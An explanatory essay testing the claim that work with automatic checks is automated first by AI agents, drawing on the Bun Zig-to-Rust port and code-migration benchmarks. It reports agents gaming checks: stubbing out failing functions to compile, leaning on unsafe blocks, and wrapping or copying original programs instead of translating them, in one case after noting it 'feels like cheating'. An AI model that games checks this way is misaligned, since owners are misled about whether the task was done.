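# Verifiability as a predictor of which software work AI agents automate first

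## The claim that work with automatic checks is automated first

Verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably a person or a program can check whether an output is right. Since 2025, several AI researchers have proposed using it to predict which work AI will take over first, in place of older predictors such as how repetitive the work is. Software is a natural place to test the proposal because programmers have spent decades building tools that check programs, and AI agents already write a lot of code. An agent here is an AI model that works toward a goal in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal.

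Code migration, which means moving existing software to another language, framework, build system or version without changing what it does, suits the proposal unusually well. For example, a calendar program might have a one-line Python function that takes a day of the week, numbered 0 to 6, and a number of days to move. The function adds the two and returns the remainder after division by 7. Moving 10 days from day 2 gives 12, and the remainder is day 5. An agent porting this function to another language, Rust, writes what looks like the same line, with the same percent sign for the remainder. It then runs two automatic checks, which are procedures that judge an output without a person. The Rust compiler, which turns code into a runnable program and rejects code that breaks the language's rules, reports no errors. A parity test runs the old and new functions on the same inputs and compares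 the results.

Suppose the parity test tries every weekday with moves of 0 to 1,000 days. All 7,007 results match, so the port passes even though it mishandles some negative moves. Moving back 5 days from day 2 gives −3. Python's remainder for −3 is 4, the correct weekday, but Rust's is −3, which isn't a weekday. This is a false pass, meaning that the automatic check accepts a wrong output. A test with a few negative moves would have caught the mistake in milliseconds and given the agent the input that exposed it. Nobody would have had to write down the right answers, because the old function computes them for any input.

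### Two statements of the claim

The AI researcher Jason Wei starts *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) from the observation that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. In Sudoku, the standard example, the time to solve a puzzle grows exponentially with its size, while the time to check a solution grows only polynomially (*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, 2025). Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as much work as computing it. Checking can also be harder than solving. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years.

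Wei derives "verifier's law" from this. Under this law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei gives five conditions, and the weekday function shows what each one requires.

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is. For the port, the old function settles the matter.
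2. Fast to verify: a check takes seconds at most.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once, as a thousand candidate ports could on a thousand processors.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible. The parity test without negative moves fails here.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions and not only pass or fail them, for instance by the share of inputs on which old and new agree.

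Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a shorter version, *Verifiability*, in November 2025. Karpathy considers how far an AI can "practice" a task, which requires an environment that is resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one). None of Wei's five corresponds to resetting, which matters for work whose effects can't be undone. An agent can delete a bad port and start again, but nobody can rerun a negotiation with the same customer. Karpathy's list has no explicit condition about noise, so the weekday port, with its faulty test, meets all three conditions and still comes out wrong.

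Wei also points out that preparation can make a task more verifiable. An answer key makes a competition math problem trivial to check, and test cases with ample coverage do the same for a programming exercise. Verifiability therefore depends on both the task and what people have built around it. In an April 2026 talk, published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) went further and said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, even writing, if a panel of language models acts as judge. That may well be true, but if people can then call a task "verifiable" just because an agent succeeded at it, no result could contradict the claim that verifiable work is automated first. A fair test has to rate how well a task can be checked before looking at how the agent did.

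Wei's own evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. But virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, as Wei notes, because a benchmark that did not would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, since there are hardly any hard-to-verify benchmarks on which to check whether progress was slower.

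### How this differs from "routine work goes first"

Karpathy argues that trained neural networks automate work that people can verify, whereas hand-written software automates work that they can specify as a fixed procedure, such as typing or bookkeeping. By his reasoning, someone in the 1980s predicting which jobs computers would change should have asked whether a programmer could specify the work in this way.

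The labor economists Autor, Levy and Murnane argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) that computers replace workers in cognitive and manual tasks that follow explicit rules, and complement workers in nonroutine problem-solving and complex communication. This implied that programmers' jobs were fairly safe.

The two views differ most on routine work that has no automatic check and on work that has one but is far from routine. A monthly status report follows a familiar pattern, so under the older view it should be automated early, yet no program can check whether the report is right. Wei's favorite example of the second kind is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. It works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. No one could write down the steps for solving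 that problem, but any proposed packing is easy to score.

Data on exposure to language models count against the older routine-task view. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reviews an estimate that 80% of US workers hold jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks are exposed, with the heaviest exposure in well-paid occupations that require a degree. But the estimate relies on human annotators and GPT-4 to judge whether each task is exposed, and doesn't measure how much work has been handed to AI. It also doesn't sort tasks by how easily they can be checked, so it doesn't support the verifiability view.

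*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a theoretical model of how the human effort a job needs changes as the job grows, depending on the work's novelty and verifiability. In this model, an agent handles familiar, checkable work alone, such as a routine bug fix, so human effort stays roughly constant. If familiar work can't be checked automatically, a person has to review the output, and effort grows with the job. When the work is novel but has a good test suite, the agent can correct its own errors, but effort still grows because a person must specify what the output should be, even if the tests are perfect.

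Software migration mostly avoids the problem of incomplete specifications because the old program is itself a complete specification, including behavior nobody remembers asking for. Agents may therefore succeed at porting as much because they have the whole specification as because they can check their work automatically, and evidence from migration alone cannot separate the two explanations.

### Three ways a check could help

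In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of output that passed more likely. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that when people agree on the answer and a program can compute the verdict, the same output always earns the same reward, without noise from disagreement among graders. A consistent check can still be wrong, though. If the parity test for the weekday port includes no negative moves, it rewards the incorrect port every time, and a model trained on its verdicts learns the mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model satisfies the check without doing the task the check was meant to measure. A crude example in migration would be a "port" that stores the expected answers to the test inputs in a table and looks them up.

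A model can be trained on tasks that have automatic checks and then used on tasks that don't. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes problems that can themselves be checked from problems where only a related set of training problems can be. Competition math is an example of the second kind, because developers train models on problems with known answers and the models then attempt new ones without an answer key. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of well-tested ports might do well on an old codebase with no tests. How far such learning carries over is the largest unknown in the argument. Karpathy describes unverifiable tasks as depending on "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed". If the learning carries over well, checkable work will be automated only slightly earlier than other work.

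While working on a task, an agent can compile its code, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. How much this helps depends on the quality of the checks for that particular task, regardless of what was in the model's training.

An automatic check makes it easier for the code's owner to decide whether to use an agent's work. In much of software, that work arrives as a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase that its maintainers merge or reject. Without a check, they have to read the code. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing a 200-line script can take more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must reconstruct the author's logic before judging it. When an agent ports a program, a report showing that the new version matches the original on a million inputs replaces some of that reading. It would do so even if the agent had never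 seen the test and got the port right on its first try.

The three routes lead to different expectations. Deleting a project's tests before the agent starts should barely change its success rate if automatic checks help mainly through training, but should lower it if they help mainly by letting the agent retry. If an engineer instead hides the tests from the agent and shows the results only to the owner, a faster merge would suggest that checks make it easier for the owner to accept the work.

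### The arithmetic of retrying

An agent with an automatic check can retry a task until an attempt passes, so it can often succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to be right. Suppose the check is perfect and attempts are independent, each with probability p of being right. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with p = 0.2 has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, and one with p = 0.02 has an 87% chance within a hundred.

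Independence is a fair assumption for repeated tries at one fixed task. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzed logs in which a small model had tried each of 500 math problems 256 times in each of five sessions. After accounting for each problem's difficulty, it found a correlation of about 0.0007 between tries on the same problem. The paper also shows that putting an average success rate into the formula gives only an upper bound when tasks differ in difficulty, because extra tries help little on easy tasks or on ones the model cannot do. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older and small model, solved an average problem in a math benchmark 27% of the time. Ten tries would solve 96% of the problems if all were equally hard. The measured rates for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, and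 a check can pick out a right answer only if the model produces one.

Now let the check make mistakes. Say it passes a right answer with probability s and a wrong answer with probability f. An attempt is right and passes with probability ps; it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The agent throws away everything that fails and stops at the first pass, so the chance that the accepted answer is right is

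ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Iyengar derives the same expression as an upper limit that more attempts cannot raise. If a check passes every right answer (s = 1) and one in ten wrong answers (f = 0.1), an accepted answer is right 71% of the time when p = 0.2 but 17% of the time when p = 0.02. Accuracy falls on the harder task because there are 49 wrong answers for each right one, and the check passes nearly five of them.

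| Chance of success per attempt | Wrong answers the check passes | Right answer accepted within ten attempts | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| 20% | 1 in 10 | 69% | 28% | 4% |
| 2% | none | 18% | 0% | 82% |
| 2% | 1 in 10 | 12% | 59% | 28% |

(Rows may not add to 100 because of rounding.)

The last row is the most worrying because, on a hard task, an agent with the leaky check usually returns a wrong answer that passed. With a perfect check it usually returns nothing, so its owner knows it failed. A test suite that is good enough for easy work can be nearly useless for hard work, because the check has to be much stricter when p is low. For accepted answers to be 90% reliable, the check can pass at most about one wrong answer in 36 at p = 0.2, and about one in 440 at p = 0.02.

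Measured figures show the same pattern. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry short Python exercises until they passed the few tests supplied with each, then ran a much larger hidden set of tests on the passing answers. For one small model of the time, they estimated a success rate per attempt of 87% on the easier exercises and 13% on the harder ones, and estimated that the original tests passed a quarter of wrong answers. With those numbers, the formula gives 96% and 37% as the shares of passing answers that are correct. One false pass closely resembles the weekday port. Asked to return the positive numbers in a list, a model wrote code that also cut off everything after the decimal point, and the original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced false passes at higher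 rates, so f depends on the agent as well as on the check. If a false pass does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the best policy for each of four models was to stop after at most five attempts, even if computing were free.

Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If s falls to one half and f is zero, every accepted answer is still right, but the agent needs about 21 attempts instead of ten to reach 89%. Real software checks make both kinds of error. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) warned of this in unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and give less assurance than a checker of mathematical proofs. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which built a benchmark on reviving old software with coding agents, reports 28 defects in its own checks, of which 24 failed right work and 2 passed wrong work. The researchers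 first blamed the model in all but one case, so a low score on a software benchmark can partly reflect faults in the benchmark.

In practice, agents also depart from the formula by repairing their code more often than they retry from scratch. An error message naming the input on which two programs disagree should raise p on the next attempt, which makes the formula too pessimistic. But an agent that keeps adjusting its code until the messages stop is searching for whatever the check accepts, which can also raise f.

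### Ability, autonomy and adoption

"Automated first" can refer to three separate outcomes. Ability is whether an agent can do a task, autonomy is how far it does so without a person, and adoption is whether anyone puts the result to use. These outcomes can differ even on a job as small as the weekday function. The agent can write a correct port, but only after a person has thought of adding negative moves to the test, and the calendar's owner may not want a Rust version.

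If the claim holds for ability, agents should succeed more often on tasks with better checks, when the tasks take a human expert equally long and require equally new ideas. Researchers often measure ability by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes at a given rate, usually 50%. Models should therefore have longer time horizons on tasks with better checks. It would count against the claim if agents succeeded equally often on matched tasks with good and poor checks. It would also count against the claim if success fell sharply as programs grew even though the tests remained thorough, because something other than checking would then be the limit.

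Karpathy argued in a 2026 talk that AI ability depends on a task being verifiable "plus 'labs care'", meaning that AI companies chose to train on it. He attributed the sharp improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to someone at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data. Code is easy to check, but it is also valuable and companies train heavily on it, so either factor could explain a finding that agents program better than they plan strategy. Comparing one kind of software work with another is more informative, because the companies' attention varies less there than between programming and, say, management.

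If the claim holds for autonomy, people will step in less often, for the same amount of work, where automatic checks are better. This prediction would fail if engineers with excellent tests still had to make as many decisions as engineers without them, such as which old behaviors to keep or whether to carry over a known bug. Good results from agents working unattended for long stretches on tasks that nobody can check automatically would also be evidence against it.

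Adoption is furthest from what the retry formula describes. The claim predicts that owners accept work with automatic checks sooner and after reading less of it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes an economic version of the claim, in which safe automation requires affordable verification as well as a cheap agent. The clearest evidence against the claim would be owners frequently rejecting code that passes every test. There is reason to expect some rejections, since Karpathy complains that agents' code often works but is bloated, copy-pasted and brittle. He suspects that training includes either no reward for good style or an inadequate one. Owners might also adopt unchecked work just as readily as checked work, because the drafts are useful and mistakes in them do little harm.

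All three predictions are subject to selection bias. People choose which jobs to give to agents, and a sensible manager starts with the code that has the best tests. A long list of successful, well-tested migrations would fit the claim, but this habit would produce the same list even if checks made no difference to the agents. Better evidence comes from failures with strong checks, successes with weak ones, and pairs of similar jobs with different checks.

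## Bun's million-line port from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, AI agents ported Bun from Zig to Rust in eleven days. Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its unusually thorough test suite made the port an obvious job to give to agents, so the port's success alone is weak evidence that checks matter. The port is more useful for seeing where checks helped and where they didn't, because Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and ran the port, recounts it step by step in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

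Sumner also works for Anthropic, which sells the model used for the port. The company bought Bun in December 2025, uses it inside its coding agent, Claude Code, and gave Sumner a pre-release version of the model, Claude Fable 5. The pull request is public, so outsiders can inspect the code, the tests and much of the history. But they have to rely on what Anthropic and Sumner report about the cost and how often he had to step in.

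Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers free memory by hand. If they forget to, the program slowly uses up memory, and if they free something twice or use it after freeing it, the program can crash. Bun had many such bugs. Rust's compiler rejects most of them before the program runs, so Sumner wanted the port partly to get a stricter automatic check on all later work.

### Preparation

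A test suite can only check a port if it runs on both versions. Many can't, because their tests call internal functions that disappear in a rewrite. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, and the team already ran them on every commit of the Zig version. A guide that Anthropic based on this and other ports also recommends running the suite on deliberately broken code to confirm that it fails.

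Sumner made the two largest decisions alone: the agents would replace everything at once, and they would keep the old architecture, so that the Rust code would look like a line-by-line conversion. Sumner then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote a rulebook from the discussion. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the rulebook ran to about 600 lines. One rule banned Rust's built-in asynchronous functions, because Bun schedules its own work. Another barred agents from using raw pointers just to avoid compiler errors about memory.

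The rulebook couldn't cover everything, because Rust code has to make clear which part of a program owns each piece of memory and for how long, and in Zig often only the programmer knows this. Agents traced every field of every data structure through the code and proposed an answer, and two more agents tried to refute each proposal. The results went into a table, which the guide calls a gap inventory. In *Lessons learned*, an outside analysis of the pull request compiled with AI agents, michaellady (2026) counted 2,253 rows in the table. No program could check whether the rulebook or the table was right, so Sumner read both himself after the agents had reviewed them.

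At this stage, Anthropic's guide also calls for a map of which files depend on which, so that agents can translate them in a workable order. Bun's port was messier because Zig had compiled Bun as a single unit, whereas Sumner wanted about 100 separate Rust units, called crates, which can't depend on one another in a circle. An attempt to remove the circular dependencies before the translation fell short, and agents had to remove the rest afterward.

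The next step was a trial on three files. In Sumner's account, one agent translated each file, two checked the translation against the original and the rulebook, and a fourth corrected it. Anthropic describes a somewhat different exercise, in which one agent translated the files by following the rulebook, another translated them as a senior Rust engineer would, and a third compared the results to write new rules. Anthropic says the trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through all 1,448 files.

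### Translating without a compiler

Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once on the 1,448 files. The first attempt broke down after about two minutes, when agents sharing one copy of the code ran version-control commands that hid or discarded each other's work. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands and split the agents among four copies of the code. Sumner also barred the agents from running the Rust compiler, which takes minutes on a project this size and would have delayed them all. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

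Throughout this phase, there was no automatic check on the code. Only other copies of the same model reviewed it. They saw each change without the author's reasoning and were instructed to assume it was wrong. They found real bugs. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection and free its memory a moment later, but Rust freed the same memory immediately. The library would have kept using that memory and then freed it a second time. The code compiled without errors, so the compiler would not have caught the bug.

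When the agents had resolved the circular dependencies and compiled everything, they got about 16,000 errors, or roughly one for every 60 lines of the eventual pull request. The full error rate was higher, since compilers don't catch most mistakes in behavior. Still, the count suggests that the model, with the old code as a complete specification, made substantial progress before any automatic check gave it feedback.

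### The compile, smoke-test and test-suite loops

From here on, automatic checks determined what the agents worked on. A script ran the compiler, saved the errors to a file and sorted them by crate. One agent fixed a batch of errors, two reviewed the fix and a fourth applied the corrections. Gergely says this stage took about twelve hours, from midnight to late morning, while the team slept.

A function that does nothing can still compile, though. When told to get every crate to compile, some agents engaged in reward hacking by replacing functions that had errors with stubs, which are empty placeholders. The agents also began adding long comments justifying their workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behavior stopped within a few hours.

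The next step was smoke tests, which are quick checks that a program starts. The first goal was for Bun to print its version number, but it crashed immediately. Agents collected the crash reports, grouped them by command and fixed the crashes until Bun could run a test file. They then worked through the test suite, about 100 files at a time, before moving to the servers that test Bun on six combinations of operating system and processor. The number of test files failing on those servers fell from 972, nearly a quarter of the total, to 23 in two days. All the tests passed on Linux a day and a half later, and Windows took longer.

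On one version of Linux, the test suite has 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million comparisons. Once everything passed, Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running and hadn't been skipped, tried some commands, and merged the port on May 14.

Some programmers, including xiphias2 on Hacker News, suspected that the agents had changed the tests instead of the code. Sumner replied to xiphias2 that nobody had deleted a test file or removed a check from an existing test. The merge did change 28 test files, mostly by adding tests. One change raised the nesting depth at which a parser should give up, from 25,000 levels to 200,000, because the Rust version uses less memory per level. That seems reasonable, but it required a judgment that the old expected answer no longer applied, which running the tests couldn't provide. Sumner also said that five of the new tests recorded known bugs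 in the port and were switched off until someone fixed the bugs. The port therefore passed the whole existing suite while the developers already knew of bugs that the suite didn't cover.

michaellady found no approving review by a person on the pull request. Sumner did read a lot of the Rust next to the original Zig, mainly to see whether the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, but nobody could have read a million lines in eleven days.

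### Cost, duration and unsafe code

Sumner puts the model usage at about $165,000 at list prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. The comparison slightly favors the agents because it leaves out Sumner's own time, the years of work on the test suite, and everything after the merge, including eleven rounds of AI security review. The estimate for engineers is also a guess, since nobody would have paid for a manual port. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time.

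Other accounts give different figures. Vaughan, in *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites*, says the port took six days and passed 99.8% of the tests. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*, traces the 99.8% to a post by Sumner five days before the merge. That was about six days after the start, so both numbers probably describe the port around May 9. By the merge, the port had taken eleven days and passed 100% of the tests. Counts of commits (saved sets of changes) range from 5,512 to 6,778, mostly because people treat merged side branches differently.

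Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe", which permits operations that the compiler can't verify and leaves the programmer responsible for them. An AI-generated audit that Bun (2026) published a week after the merge counted 13,365 such blocks. In July, Sumner said that about 4% of the code was unsafe, or roughly 27,000 of 780,000 lines. The two figures describe nearly the same code, because most of the blocks are a single line long, though the block count sounds more alarming than the percentage.

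Vaughan contrasts Bun's 13,365 unsafe blocks with 73 in uv, another large tool written in Rust. The comparison isn't fair, because Bun is built around a JavaScript engine written in C++, and calls into C++ code generally need an unsafe block. But the engine doesn't explain all of them. The audit estimated that about 9,300 blocks could become safe code and about 4,000 had to stay. Many of those 9,300 exist because Sumner told the agents to preserve the Zig architecture, which Rust's memory rules often don't allow. The agents therefore got some of the port past the compiler by switching off the check that Sumner had wanted from Rust. The audit also found functions labeled safe that weren't. Vaughan says there were five.

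### What the tests missed

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, meaning things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. The team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, like the percent sign in the weekday function.

One bug in the port broke live reloading for some projects. The original Zig code called a function that added a file to Bun's live-reloading list, and it made that call inside an assertion, a check that stops the program if a condition is false. Zig's assertion always runs the code inside it. The agents replaced it with Rust's `debug_assert!`, which is removed from release builds along with everything inside it, so the released program did not add the file. Developers testing a debug build would have seen nothing wrong.

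In another case, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the Zig code used a much larger number. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects need more than that, but no test was big enough to reach the limit.

michaellady describes a subtler group that agents found before the merge. When a Rust function has exclusive access to some data, the compiler assumes that nothing else will change it and may reuse a value it read earlier. In Bun, a piece of JavaScript can run in the middle of such a function and change the data anyway. Agents flagged 277 suspicious places, then read the machine code and confirmed that 23 of them really did go wrong. One of the 23 was still in the merged code. The analysis infers, plausibly, that the test suite would not have caught these on its own.

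It also points out that no stage of the port ran the Zig and Rust versions side by side on fresh inputs. The agents mostly read the Zig program as text, and they tested against the expected answers already in the test suite. After the merge, the team began feeding generated inputs to Bun's parsers around the clock, which by July had led to about 15 fixes from 100 billion runs. A security review led to fixes for 36 more problems within two days of the merge. Three automatically written repairs were rejected during the review because two created new memory errors and the third didn't close the vulnerability.

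Claude Code, whose maker owns Bun, switched to the Rust version in June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting the released program. Everyone else could get the Rust version only as a preview until August 20, when Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026), in *Bun 1.4*, announced the first stable release, fourteen weeks after the merge. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists a series of missed release dates beginning on July 7. The port may not be the only reason for the delay, since the release also contained many new features. Outside companies have since adopted the Rust version. In October, Allam (2026), in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, reported that the hosting company Trigger.dev offers a version of its service that runs entirely on Bun 1.4.4.

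### Building a check from the old program

Few projects have tests like Bun's. When Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, ported an internal tool from Python to TypeScript, he had no test suite that would still work afterward. According to Anthropic's guide, the port produced 165,000 lines over a weekend. He wanted faster release builds, which took about eight minutes per platform in Python and now take about two seconds.

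Krieger redesigned the program instead of converting it line by line, so the rulebook was a design document. The agents tested it by carrying out the whole migration three times. After each of the first two runs, Krieger discarded the code and revised the rules. The TypeScript compiler takes only seconds to run, so the agents ran it constantly as they translated, which Sumner's agents couldn't do with the Rust compiler.

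Claude wrote a small script that ran seven real-world scenarios through both programs and reported any difference in behavior. Krieger treated every difference in these parity tests as a bug, and a separate agent worked on each failing scenario until all seven passed. Claude then designed a larger test suite, ran it four nights in a row, and fixed what broke, including small faults that the seven scenarios had missed.

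Anthropic concludes that a missing test suite needn't block a migration, because the agent can build one. This seems right for migrations. As with the weekday function, the old program supplied the correct outputs, so only the inputs had to be chosen, and a model can easily propose thousands of them.

`bun check`, a later port by the Bun team of Microsoft's program for finding type errors in TypeScript code, passes all 51,210 official conformance tests. The team judged that this wasn't enough, so it also took 72 popular open-source projects, deliberately broke their configuration, for example by leaving out the packages they depend on, and compared the two programs' errors down to the line and column (*Bun v1.4.3*, Sumner, 2026). Microsoft's program supplied the expected errors, so nobody had to work out what they should be for each broken project.

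The method depends entirely on having Microsoft's program to compare against. If Krieger had asked for a new tool instead, Claude would have had to supply both the inputs and the expected outputs, and if it had misunderstood the tool's purpose, its tests could easily have shared the code's mistake. So the two ports show that checks are easy to build where an old program exists, but they are little evidence about software that doesn't exist yet. Even in a migration, comparing against the old program shows only what it used to do. Bun's agents copied an indexing error from the Zig code, and where an owner wants some behavior to change, a person still has to decide which differences are intended.

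Anthropic's guide mentions ten migrations by its developers in one month, but describes only these two and reports no failures. Agents still fail at many of the language rewrites in benchmarks, so two successes chosen by the model's maker don't show how often such migrations succeed.

### How far autonomy has moved

A year or two before Bun's port, Google used a language model in 39 code migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months (Ziftci et al., *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, 2025). A tool located the code to change and the model proposed edits, but the developers steered each migration and checked and corrected the results. The model wrote 69% of the 93,574 edits, and the developers estimated that it halved the time they spent.

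In the Bun port, agents wrote all the code, and when they got something wrong, Sumner changed their instructions instead of fixing the code himself. He still spent most of the eleven days reading the agents' output for signs of trouble. Gergely thinks that repeating the feat would require an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well.

Sumner personally went through the rulebook and the gap inventory, which had no automatic check. The compile loop was checked automatically and ran overnight. This fits the prediction that people step in less where automatic checks are better. According to Anthropic's guide, the compile, smoke-test and test-suite stages likewise need progressively less human judgment. But those stages also come last, after the big decisions, so the order of the work could produce the same pattern.

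The difference from Google is due partly to who had to approve the changes, as well as to better models and better checks. Google's developers changed code that belonged to many teams, whose engineers had to review and accept each change. Sumner ran the project, wrote the rules and could merge a million lines without anyone else's approval.

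## Benchmarks for migrating whole repositories

Benchmarks can show how often agents fail at migrations because they give many agents the same jobs and count every attempt. If every job has an automatic check, the presence of a check can't explain large differences in the results. Those must come from differences in the checks' quality or from something unrelated to checking.

### Twenty migrations and three gates

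*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 20 open-source projects to migrate. Seven projects change language; for example, the compression library zlib moves from C to Java. Seven change framework, the library around which an application is organized. Three change the platform they run on, and three change the build tools that turn source code into an installable package. The agent works alone and offline for 6 to 30 hours, depending on the project. It can run the original program without limit but never sees the grader's tests.

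Tests alone aren't enough to grade a migration. When an agent fixes a bug, some test fails before the fix and passes after it. But a program awaiting migration already passes all its tests, so an agent could return it unchanged and get a perfect score. Writing more tests doesn't help, because the original program passes those too.

The first gate is therefore an audit of whether the migration happened. A language model reads the old and new source code and answers five to ten questions about each project, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer is used. Failing any question results in a score of zero.

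The second gate consists of 130,118 behavior checks, which the researchers made by running the original programs and recording what they did. A migration has to pass every check for its project. At the third gate, six coding agents get an hour each to find an input on which the old and new programs differ. To prove a difference, an agent must submit a test that passes on the original and fails on the migrated version. A migration that clears the first two gates gets 40 points, plus 10 for each agent that finds no difference.

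Eight models, run at various levels of reasoning effort, made 520 attempts. Of the 340 that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the behavior checks, but only 88 (26%) passed all of them. The six agents found a difference in 60 of those 88, and the benchmark accepted the remaining 28, or 5.4% of all attempts. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 47.0 points at its best setting. Of the 20 projects, 13 were not solved by any model.

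The errors in the last 1% were often simple. Four models that moved a web application from the framework Vue to React failed the same single check out of 21,769. The original redirects "/" to "/#/", but the new versions don't, which breaks existing bookmarks. Any of the four models could have found this by opening the page in both versions.

Agents averaged 31.4 points on build-tool rewrites and 5.6 on language rewrites, although both kinds had recorded checks and a working original. The most likely reason is that changing the language means reproducing the whole program, while changing the build tools leaves most of it alone. The requirement to pass every check probably contributes too, because language projects have about 8,500 checks each and build-tool projects about 2,600. If an agent had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of failing each check, it would pass all 2,600 about 77% of the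 time and all 8,500 about 43% of the time. Real errors cluster, so these figures are only illustrative, but the four projects with the highest number of perfect results all have fewer than 2,700 checks. The build-tool results were not especially sound either, since the searching agents found differences in 28 of the 34 that reached them.

### Size

*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did much worse on larger programs, as expected if the amount of code to rewrite matters. Its 21 programs all take commands from a terminal or requests over the web, so the same tests work in any language. Agents had to translate each program without seeing any of the 11,616 tests. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, each in its maker's own coding tool and in the open-source tool OpenCode.

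The translations passed an average of 91.3% of the tests on the three programs under 10,000 lines, 66.9% on the seven between 10,000 and 50,000 lines, and 15.3% on the eleven larger ones. A lack of tests doesn't explain the fall. The three small programs had 6, 10 and 73 tests, whereas Uncrustify, a code formatter of 162,000 lines, had 2,024, and no agent's version passed any of them. This is evidence against a simple version of the verifiability claim, in which a thorough check is enough for agents to automate a task.

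Size itself may not have been the obstacle, though. The agents had four hours per program but used between 16 and 39 minutes on average. One agent wrote 1,059 lines to replace Hugo, a website generator with 122,000 lines of code. Agents porting Taskwarrior, a to-do list program, typically implemented 10 to 12 of its more than 52 commands. They could have seen that about forty commands were missing without the hidden test suite. Some of the larger programs also required specialized knowledge. Qalculate, for instance, needs an engine for symbolic mathematics, and no agent built more than a basic calculator.

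In an earlier trial, Li's team had Claude Code return to the same translations in five successive sessions, still without access to the tests. The pass rate for its version of Tokei, which counts lines of code, rose from 7.6% to 96.4% because the agent fixed one serious bug in an otherwise competent port. Taskwarrior, which was mostly missing, rose only from 19.9% to 21.1%.

Size predicts scores much less well in Hong and colleagues' results. Across their 20 projects, the rank correlation between number of lines and average score is only about 0.09. The agents scored highest on two projects of 79,000 and 89,000 lines, where they could leave most of the code unchanged. They scored zero on the smallest of the seven language rewrites, which has 4,393 lines. But none of those seven exceeds 40,000 lines, so they provide little evidence about the size range in which Li's agents did worst.

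Li's two models date from late 2025. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) has newer scores on a similar benchmark, in which models translate each of 30 command-line programs into four other languages and ten COBOL programs into Java. The tests are again hidden. At the end of October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.8% of tests passed, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.2% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.7%. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, scored 35.0%. Vals AI has since replaced this version with one with revised tests.

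Ports are rarely perfect, which these averages don't show. In commentary written while GPT-6 Astra was still in first place, Vals AI reported that only Claude Fable 5 had fully reproduced any of the command-line programs, in 6 of 120 migrations. Claude Fable 5 averages 55.1%. The only model with complete ports was therefore not the one that passed the most tests, and a forecast based on one measure could be badly wrong about the other.

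### Passing the tests without migrating

In 30 of the attempts Hong and colleagues graded, the program passed every behavior check but failed the audit. Typical shortcuts include copying a C file under a new name or writing a thin layer of Rust that calls the old C code.

Li's team saw many more such shortcuts before it banned them. In a trial on ten programs, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 99.5% of the tests but translated only three of the programs. For five others it wrote a wrapper that ran the original, and for the remaining two it used an outside library or an existing project. Claude Code translated nine but scored lower on the tests. While working on jq, a tool for processing data files, Codex considered running the original program, wrote "but that feels like cheating", and then did so anyway. The final instructions banned such shortcuts and warned that they would score zero,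 and Li and colleagues report that the shortcuts stopped.

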